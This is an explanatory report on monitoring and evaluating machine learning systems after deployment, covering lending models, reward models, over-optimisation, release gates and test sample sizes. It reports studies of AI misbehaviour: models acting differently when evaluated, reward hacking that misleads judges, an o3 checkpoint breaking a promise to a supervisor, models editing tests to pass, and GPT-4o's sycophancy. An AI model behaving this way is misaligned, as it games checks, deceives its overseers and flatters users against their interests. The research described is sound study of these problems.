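# Monitoring and evaluating machine learning systems after deployment, and what audit records do

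## How evaluation controls a system in use

A machine learning system is software that uses one or more models, whose behaviour comes from past data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use such systems to estimate which applicants will repay a loan. Technology companies offer the public large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to requests. The people responsible for either kind of system evaluate it during training, before release, and for as long as it stays in service.

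The practice of monitoring software in use is older than modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to "DevOps", an approach to quality assurance throughout software delivery that was taking hold by 2008. "MLOps" later extended the approach to traditional machine learning. The older checks, such as those on speed and availability, are not enough for a model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that a system can stay online and return technically valid answers while the quality of those answers declines.

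### The control loop

*Overview of the Field*, a chapter from a report on control engineering, describes how a modern controller senses how a system is operating, compares this with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and acts on the system to bring it about. A thermostat, for example, measures a building's temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the heating on or off. If it were disconnected from the heating, it would still measure the temperature accurately but would no longer control it. Similarly, an evaluation controls a machine learning system only if some person or mechanism has to act differently depending on the result.

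Delay makes control harder, even for a thermostat. Heating systems and sensors respond with a lag, so a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the building reaches the set temperature. The lags in lending are far longer, since a borrower may take a year or more to default.

Software researchers use a version of the loop with four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) describes how the monitor updates the store, the analyser uses it to determine whether the system needs to change, the planner selects a new configuration, and the executor puts it in place. In *Harmonica* (2026), a demonstration system for deployed models, the store contains logs of predictions and past adaptations, limits that measurements should stay within, policies for when they don't, and earlier versions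 of the models for reuse when similar conditions return. The design depends on these records, because a team needs saved versions to restore an earlier model and logged predictions to compare with what later happened.

The loop for a system that people run therefore has five steps: measure, compare with a standard, decide, act and record. Naveed and colleagues instead divide the work into defining, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. They count something as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change, and an alert alone does not count.

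### The example of a lender

Consider a lender whose model estimates each applicant's probability of default and sorts applicants into three bands.

| Band | Share of applicants | Default rate | Defaults per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 2% | 100 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 5% | 150 |
| High risk | 20% | 12% | 240 |
| All applicants | 100% | 4.9% | 490 |

The overall rate is the average of the three band rates, weighted by the size of each band: 0.50 × 2% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.20 × 12% = 4.9%.

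A case's label is its correct answer, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. Somebody first has to define default. In the lending data behind *LendNova* (2026), a credit-risk model, a customer defaults if, within 18 months, the lender writes the debt off as uncollectible or the account falls 90 days overdue. The lender in this example waits one year for its labels, which is at the short end of the 12 to 36 months that *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives for credit scoring. The same paper gives 30 to 180 days for fraud. The delay can be longer in other fields. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives months to years for insurance claims and years for some clinical outcomes.

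Some labels never arrive, because the lender learns about repayment only where it granted a loan. Suppose it refused everyone in the high-risk band. It would lend to 8,000 out of 10,000 applicants and see 250 defaults, a rate of 3.1%. Its records would not show whether the other 2,000 would have defaulted at 6%, 12% or 20%. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain why this distorts evaluation as well as training. The accepted applicants are those an earlier model rated as least risky, so a test on them alone overstates how well a new model would perform on everyone who applies. Unlike the thermostat, a lending system determines which measurements will exist next year when it grants or refuses loans today.

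### Training, release, service and repair

The same five steps recur at four points in the life of the lender's model, with different people or mechanisms in each part.

| | Measure | Compare with | Decide and act | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Error on past loans | The lowest average error so far | An algorithm adjusts the model | Training data and settings |
| Release | Test results of the new version | Pass marks fixed beforehand | A named manager approves or holds the version | Test report and approval |
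| Service | Applicants' details, band shares, late labels | Last year's figures | A monitor raises an alarm and a person on duty takes it up | Logs of predictions and alarms |
| Repair | Cause and extent of the fault | Normal service | The team restores an earlier version, retrains the model or limits its use | Account of the failure |

In training, the measurement is a loss function, a formula that scores each of the model's errors. Training tries to make the average loss small. If the model gives an applicant a 2% chance of default, the loss is large if the applicant defaults and small if the applicant repays. A request to a language model seldom has a single right answer, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on human judgements of which outputs are better, and use its scores to train or check the first. This is the tightest of the four loops because the algorithm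 applies each correction automatically, so the people in charge exercise their control when they choose the formula and the data.

A release gate holds back a new version until it passes stated tests or a named person approves it. If a team runs the tests but releases on the planned date regardless of the results, the tests provide information but do not act as a gate.

Once the model is in service, the main concern is drift, a change over time in the data it receives. Input drift is a change in the inputs themselves. In the lender's case, a recession might bring more applicants who resemble past high-risk borrowers, so that the bands hold 40%, 30% and 30% of applicants instead of 50%, 30% and 20%. Even if the default rate in each band stays the same, the overall rate rises from 4.9% to 5.9%. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to the right answer. The applicants might look the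 same as before, and fill the bands in the original proportions, but default more often. If the bands' default rates rise from 2%, 5% and 12% to 3%, 6% and 13%, the overall rate is again 5.9%.

If its loans are of equal size, the lender loses the same amount of money in both cases. It can see the first change in the application forms within weeks, but the second does not appear there, so the lender has to wait a year for the labels. Every 10,000 loans it grants in the meantime carry 100 additional defaults. Published monitoring work focuses heavily on the first kind of change, which is easier to detect. Naveed and colleagues found that changes in the inputs were among the properties monitored most often, while only two of their 94 sources monitored concept drift.

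Repair begins when someone responds to an alarm. The team may roll the service back to an earlier version, retrain the model on newer data, fix a faulty data source, or restrict what the system does. The team also needs comparison here to check that the repair worked.

The last column of the table lists audit records, which are documents or logs that an organisation keeps so that others can later check what it built, tested, decided or did. They include model cards, which describe a model's limits, and risk registers, which list its known risks. An audit record helps with the next turn of the loop if the people who make the next decision use it. If they don't, it may still help an outside investigator after a failure, which is a different and later form of control.

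### Why testing before release is not enough

When a lender tests a model once and then leaves it alone, the model runs in what control engineers call open loop, meaning that the lender acts on a plan without correcting it against results. This is not adequate here because the lender's tests cannot anticipate everything the model will encounter. Labels take a year to arrive, so the newest loans the lender can use to test a new version are already a year old at release.

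There are further reasons to evaluate generative AI, which produces text or other content, after release. Rao and colleagues note that developers carry out most pre-release tests in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same request can also produce different outputs, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good answer later. The model usually runs alongside other components, such as cloud servers, tools and filters, and any of these can fail or change. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

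The publication, numbered NIST AI 800-4 and issued in March 2026, comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts from academia and industry as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the center did the same with excerpts from the papers. The result is a set of six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question, to which the lender's case adds an illustration:

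- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? The lender would compare default rates with the model's estimates.
- Operational: does the service remain consistent across its infrastructure? Applications should not time out or go missing.
- Human factors: is the system transparent to people and of high quality? Loan officers should understand the bands and not misread them.
- Security: is the system safe from attack and misuse? Applicants may learn which false entries improve a score.
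- Compliance: does the system adhere to laws and directives? Rules on credit decisions apply here.
- Large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing? An example would be the effect on a district where most applicants meet with refusal.

A system can do well in one category and badly in another, so an organisation that says it "monitors its AI" tells readers little unless it also says what it measures.

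The main finding concerns the second step of the loop, comparison with a standard. Participants and papers repeatedly described a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants were often unsure what to measure, did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and saw a need for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. The workshops cannot establish how common these difficulties are, since the center chose the participants for two of the three and worked from near-verbatim notes. The review by Naveed and colleagues independently supports the point about tools. It covers 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, of which 45 contain no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. An organisation that buys a monitoring tool will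 therefore usually have little evidence of how well it works beyond the vendor's claims.

Survey evidence also suggests that faults after release are common. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70% of whom had encountered problems with deployed systems, most often with the accuracy of outputs. They recruited respondents through social media, direct messages and a paid panel, and 35% lived in Pakistan, so the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate for the industry. They also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, in which Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in production had no monitoring.

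### From an alarm to an action

An organisation whose monitors work perfectly can still lack both a plan for responding to what they detect and anyone with the authority to carry it out, so better detection alone would not ensure that problems are corrected. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

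The literature has the same imbalance. Naveed and colleagues found many automated techniques for detecting problems and sending alerts, but much less on finding the cause and fixing it. The difficulty their sources mentioned most was locating the cause among interacting components, in 31 cases. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next with 30, and only ten sources offered any help with them. The automated responses were mainly retraining and filters that block unacceptable outputs, and both usually follow a fixed rule whatever the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining as only one of three possible responses to concept drift, alongside calling in a person and returning to an earlier version.

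Written instructions can determine whether a monitor controls the lender's decisions. Suppose the high-risk band grows from 20% to 30% of applicants within a month. If the lender has agreed beforehand that anything above 25% requires the head of credit to review approvals in that band within two days, with the power to suspend them, then the monitor controls lending. The head of credit may investigate the change and let approvals continue, which is also a decision that the lender can record with a name and a reason. If the figure only appears on a dashboard that nobody has to open, the lender goes on granting loans as before until the labels arrive a year later.

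## Choosing what the model is trained to do well: loss functions and reward models

The lender's first control decision, made before it has a model to monitor, is how much each kind of error should count. Suppose that a default costs it 4,000, and that refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs it 400 in lost profit. A loan to someone with default probability p then has an expected gain of 400 × (1 − p) and an expected loss of 4,000 × p, which are equal when p is 400/4,400, or 9.1%. The lender should approve applicants below this cut-off, so the bands with default rates of 2% and 5% receive loans and the 12% band does not. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost for each case, given that case's class probabilities.

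If the lender counts all errors equally, the cut-off moves to 50%. No band comes close to that, so it approves everyone.

| Cut-off | Decision | Errors per 100 applicants | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | Refuse the high-risk band | 20.1 (2.5 defaults and 17.6 good borrowers refused) | 77.5 × 400 − 2.5 × 4,000 = 21,000 |
| 50% | Approve everyone | 4.9 (all defaults) | 95.1 × 400 − 4.9 × 4,000 = 18,440 |

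The more profitable policy makes four times as many errors, so a lender that chose between the two on accuracy would pick the less profitable one. The default settings of standard software can lead to the same mistake. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, warns that the library's default cut-off of 50% is unlikely to be the best. Its example uses German credit data in which accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. The rule above then gives a cut-off of one in six, or 16.7%.

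The lender can apply the costs after training or during it. Such models are usually trained with logarithmic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An estimate of 2% produces a loss of 3.91 if the applicant defaults and 0.02 if the applicant repays. The average loss is smallest when the estimates match the true default rates, as the 9.1% cut-off requires. To apply the costs during training instead, the lender can multiply the loss on every default by ten. The model then gives the high-risk band a figure of about 58%, and a cut-off of 50% produces the same decisions. But the 58% is no longer an estimate of the default rate, so a monitor that compared it with the band's actual default rate of 12% would raise a false alarm.

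The right cut-off can also change even if the applicants stay the same. If better debt recovery cut the lender's loss on a default to less than about 2,930, the high-risk band would become worth lending to. The 400 is also only the lender's cost. Of the 20 applicants the lender refuses, 17 or 18 would have repaid, and the calculation leaves out the harm to them unless someone adds it.

### Targets that stand in for something else

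A lender can set the costs of errors correctly and still train the model on the wrong target. Developers often train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters, because the data already exist or arrive sooner. For example, a lender that would otherwise wait a year for its labels could train on missed first payments, which it sees within weeks. But some people who miss a payment forgot about it and are able to pay.

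Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. Judging by signs of uncontrolled illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of care as a stand-in for the need for it, but because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

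An algorithm can have this fault and still predict costs well, so a monitor that compared predicted and actual costs could have shown good results every month. The researchers found the problem because they checked the scores against illness, which the algorithm was supposed to find but was not trained to predict.

Social media companies rank posts by how likely users are to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking drew on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of ranking gave users what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them.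 They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed). They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Yet Twitter had found in its own randomised experiments that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform, so the algorithm was working by the company's measure.

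Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the collected tweets by what users said they valued. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, but the re-ranking was exploratory. The participants were paid and came from one online platform, so they may differ from Twitter's users as a whole.

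### Training a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to build a reward model and train a language model with it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps.

The developers first collect comparisons. The language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one.

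They then train the reward model, typically a language model with an added output that gives a single number, to predict these choices. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. With a two-point lead, it is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if the person chose the other. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and a team cannot compare the raw scores of two reward models.

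The last step is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

reward = reward model's score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability under the starting model)

If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats, the usual measure of how far the model has moved from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on answers typical of the starting model and may misjudge unfamiliar ones.

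Developers often combine several signals into one reward. For open-ended questions, a language model acting as a judge can check each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the weight of the criteria an answer satisfies divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for containing no false statements. An answer that names the cause and lists the signs but includes a falsehood earns 0.8, while a shorter answer that names the cause, omits the signs and contains no falsehood earns 0.7. These weights serve the same purpose as the lender's 4,000 and 400. Changing the mix of signals can cause unintended changes in behaviour, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update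 to GPT-4o, which flattered users.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is also a proxy, and reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of continuing that search. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

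They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both, the proxy score continued to rise while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

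Here α reflects how much the early optimisation helps and β how quickly the harm builds up (this β is unrelated to the one in the penalty). The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

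One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The highest proxy score among ten answers was 0.23, for "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest was 0.90, for a sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the gold score was high again. Results for single questions are erratic, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

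Gao and colleagues give two main reasons for the shortfall. The first is that the proxy score is noisy. If it equals true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. Such noise slows progress but cannot make the true score fall. The second reason, and their main explanation for the fall, is that the proxy has to score answers unlike those it learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

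More comparisons and larger reward models both raised the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

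### What newer work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. The limit should therefore grow with ln M, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising it by only 0.7 nats, and collecting 500 times as many justifies raising it by 6.2. A team that trains longer because it has collected somewhat more feedback could easily go past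 the peak.

They tested the effect of the amount of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a formula with growth proportional to the data explained 57%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as their formula, so the experiments are better evidence that gains grow slowly than that the square root is exact. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and no people took part.

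Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a language model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and used a panel of three leading models from different companies as the reference. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), they calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

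The strong judge did not solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of the medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors or other faults. This probably explains the result, although the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. They also ran each configuration only once.

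A further finding casts doubt on the gold-model method itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score directly. Training against the direct judges produced the familiar rise and fall in gold scores. Training against the reasoning judges produced very high gold scores, but the language models achieved them with outputs that misled the gold judge and other judges. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could exploit a judge this effectively. In this study a model with 8 billion parameters did so, and the gold score did not reveal it.

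### Reward-seeking

Scores also cannot show why a model behaves well. One model may report a failed task honestly because training made it honest, as its developers intended, while another may do so because it has learned that graders, the automated processes that score its outputs, reward honesty. As long as graders reward honesty, the two models behave identically and training does not favour the first. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

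The researchers measure whose preferences a model follows by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses a given style. The two parties' preferences have to conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models treated that party's preference as a clue to what the others wanted, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was following.

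To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but for the model trained to please users, the result leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four test sets.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party they set against it. Results for conflicts between other parties changed little. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

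| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the documents describe a grader that rewards task completion | Promises broken if they describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before receiving any documents as under the first condition, so its honesty under the second condition depended heavily on which behavior the documents described as rewarded.

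Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests while being trained by other researchers. On short programming tasks, one such model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. A second model shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. Training on the invented documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody checked for. Still, the results are a reason for organisations to be careful with good test scores. If a model is reward-seeking, its score on an honesty test is stronger evidence of how it behaves when it treats honesty as rewarded than of how it will behave after deployment.

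### Finding an independent check

A reward model used to train a language model is an unreliable monitor of that model's quality after release, even though it is already available and takes little compute to run. Training has moved the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly, so the reward model's errors are now concentrated in what the language model produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the same point about accuracy on held-out comparisons. This accuracy measures how well the reward model predicts choices between answers from before optimisation, but the optimised model produces different answers.

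In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on only about 17% of medical criteria before training. During training, the score it gave rose until the last checkpoint or close to it, although the panel's score peaked much earlier. A team monitoring the weak judge's score after deployment would see no problem. A steady high score is therefore poor evidence of quality, though a sudden drop could still reveal a broken component.

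One remedy is to also grade answers with a second judge that is not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps, and tracks the gap between their scores. A judge that is always slightly generous changes the gap by a constant amount, so that bias cannot make the gap widen. The method fails if both judges share a weakness, and Liu and colleagues observed such a case. If a team repeatedly selects model versions by the second judge's score, that score also gradually becomes a training target.

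Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. The language model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training succeeds. In four runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A team can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but it cannot detect a fault in the rubric.

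Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the system's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed constant. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after the third round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original language model was the safest choice, because models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. A gold model replaced human labellers in this experiment, so the results do not show how much real human feedback would help.

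Another approach updates the reward model while the language model is being trained. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. A language model can exploit such a flaw for as long as the reward model stays the same, so the paper proposes adjusting the reward model using the language model's internal states as they change.

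Building more caution or more reasoning into the reward has had mixed results. Some methods train a model to score well under the worst plausible version of the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard method of this type reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that did better on validation tests when they reasoned first, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them to train other models. Test accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a reward model.

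A held-out judge may share the training judge's blind spots, so a team also needs some human judgements that it never uses for training. These should be judgements of the system's current answers, because older answers have the same weakness as the reward model's original data. The team can also use these judgements to correct a model judge's scores. People make errors too, and may prefer an answer that only looks right. In the medical and science experiments, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts typically agree with one another.

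## Deciding whether a new version may go live

Suppose the lender has retrained its model and must decide whether the new version should replace the old one. Tests on old loans are the easiest to run and put nobody at risk, but they are the least like real use. The most realistic tests let the new version decide about real applicants, who are harmed if its decisions are worse. Teams therefore usually start with stored data and let the new version affect more people only as the evidence in its favour grows.

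### The gates in order

Offline tests run the new version on stored cases whose answers the team already knows. The lender can score last year's loans in minutes and repeat the test after every change. A poor result may reveal a broken data field, a general loss of accuracy or worse estimates for one group of applicants. However, the lender's newest labelled loans are a year old, and it has no loan outcomes for the applicants it refused. Test sets also leave out situations their makers never thought of. Running a test costs almost nothing, but collecting good cases and replacing them as they age is expensive.

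In expert trials, people who know the field use the new version freely and look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. A loan officer might notice that the model now rates seasonal workers as high-risk, and someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour can judge its tone. The trials take skilled people's time, and their impressions are hard to compare from one version to the next. Expert trials are also poor at finding rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a team that tries 500 conversations has a 39% chance of seeing it. The team would need to try about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

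Shadow running sends live requests to both versions, but only the old version's answers take effect. The lender can see how many of this month's applicants would change bands, whether the new version is fast enough, and whether live data arrive in the format the new version requires. The lender still doesn't learn whether applicants accepted only by the new version would have repaid. Chatbots have a similar gap, because the user replies to the old version's answer, so nobody sees how the conversation with the new one would have continued. Shadow running also roughly doubles the computing bill.

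A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. It can reveal crashes, delays and a surge of complaints while limiting the number of people a fault reaches. That number may still be large, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 1% of them would have been 5 million people. A staged release also misses harms that appear slowly, such as loan defaults, which hardly ever happen in the first week. The team has to run two versions at once and wait longer for every improvement to reach everyone.

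An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the outcomes. Random assignment avoids a problem with plain staged releases, which may compare this week's users with last week's, who could differ for other reasons. An A/B test can therefore measure how the new version changes what people do, but only for the outcomes the team chose and only while the test runs. Half the participants also get whichever version turns out to be worse.

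At sign-off, a named person reads the evidence and approves the version, holds it or restricts its use. This person can weigh conflicting results and notice that nobody tested something important. Each approval takes time, so some organisations agree beforehand which routine changes may go ahead on test results alone.

### Blocking tests and tracked tests

Any of these checks can either block a release or just inform the people who decide on it. For a blocking check, the team sets a pass mark in advance, and a version that fails can't go live unless someone with authority makes an exception. For a tracked check, the team follows the results from version to version, but no result blocks a release.

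According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety evaluations that could block a launch at the time dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company was extending its tests to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception, but had used these tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

A team may have good reason to track a test result without letting it block a release. The test may be new, or nobody may know yet what a tolerable score is. Each blocking test can also stop a good version by chance. If a version must pass 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a sound version, a sound version has a 64% chance of failing at least one. However, a problem that is only tracked can stay on the list indefinitely.

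### How many cases a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real decline. Suppose the old version is right in 90% of cases and the new one in 88%, which means 20 more errors in every 1,000 cases. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, known as the test's power, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, known as the significance level. If each version answers its own random set of cases, the number of cases per version is:

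n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.88)² ≈ 3,840

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much individual results vary. The last term is the square of the fall the team wants to detect, so smaller falls require many more cases. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,750 cases per version.

If the new version is really 2 points worse, a test with only 500 cases per version would detect the fall about 17% of the time, because the standard error of the difference (its typical variation by chance) is also about 2 points. A team that treats "no significant difference" as a pass would release the worse version the other 83% of the time. Even if both versions scored 90% on their 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would include a fall of 3.7 points. A safer rule is to release the new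 version only if the test rules out a fall larger than the team can tolerate. Under this rule, the team holds the release if the test is too small to rule out such a fall.

The team needs fewer cases if both versions answer the same ones. With separate sets, one version may happen to draw more of the hard cases. With a shared set, both face the same difficulty, and the comparison depends only on the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong. The results might look like this:

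| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86% | 4% |
| Old version wrong | 2% | 8% |

The versions disagree on 6% of cases, and the old one is ahead by 2 points. The variation per case is now 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, compared with 0.1956 in the formula above, so the team needs about 1,170 cases. With 500 shared cases, the standard error is 1.1 points. The reduction in cases needed depends on how often the two versions make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the team would again need about 3,840 cases.

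Offline tests and shadow running can compare both versions on the same cases, but an A/B test can't, because each user gets only one version. An A/B test would also be a slow and expensive way for the lender to decide on a release. To detect a rise in defaults among approved borrowers from 3% to 3.5%, the lender would need about 19,700 loans per version and would then have to wait a year for the labels.

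### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, passed through several of these gates but failed in use because it made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model tended to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI said it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes.

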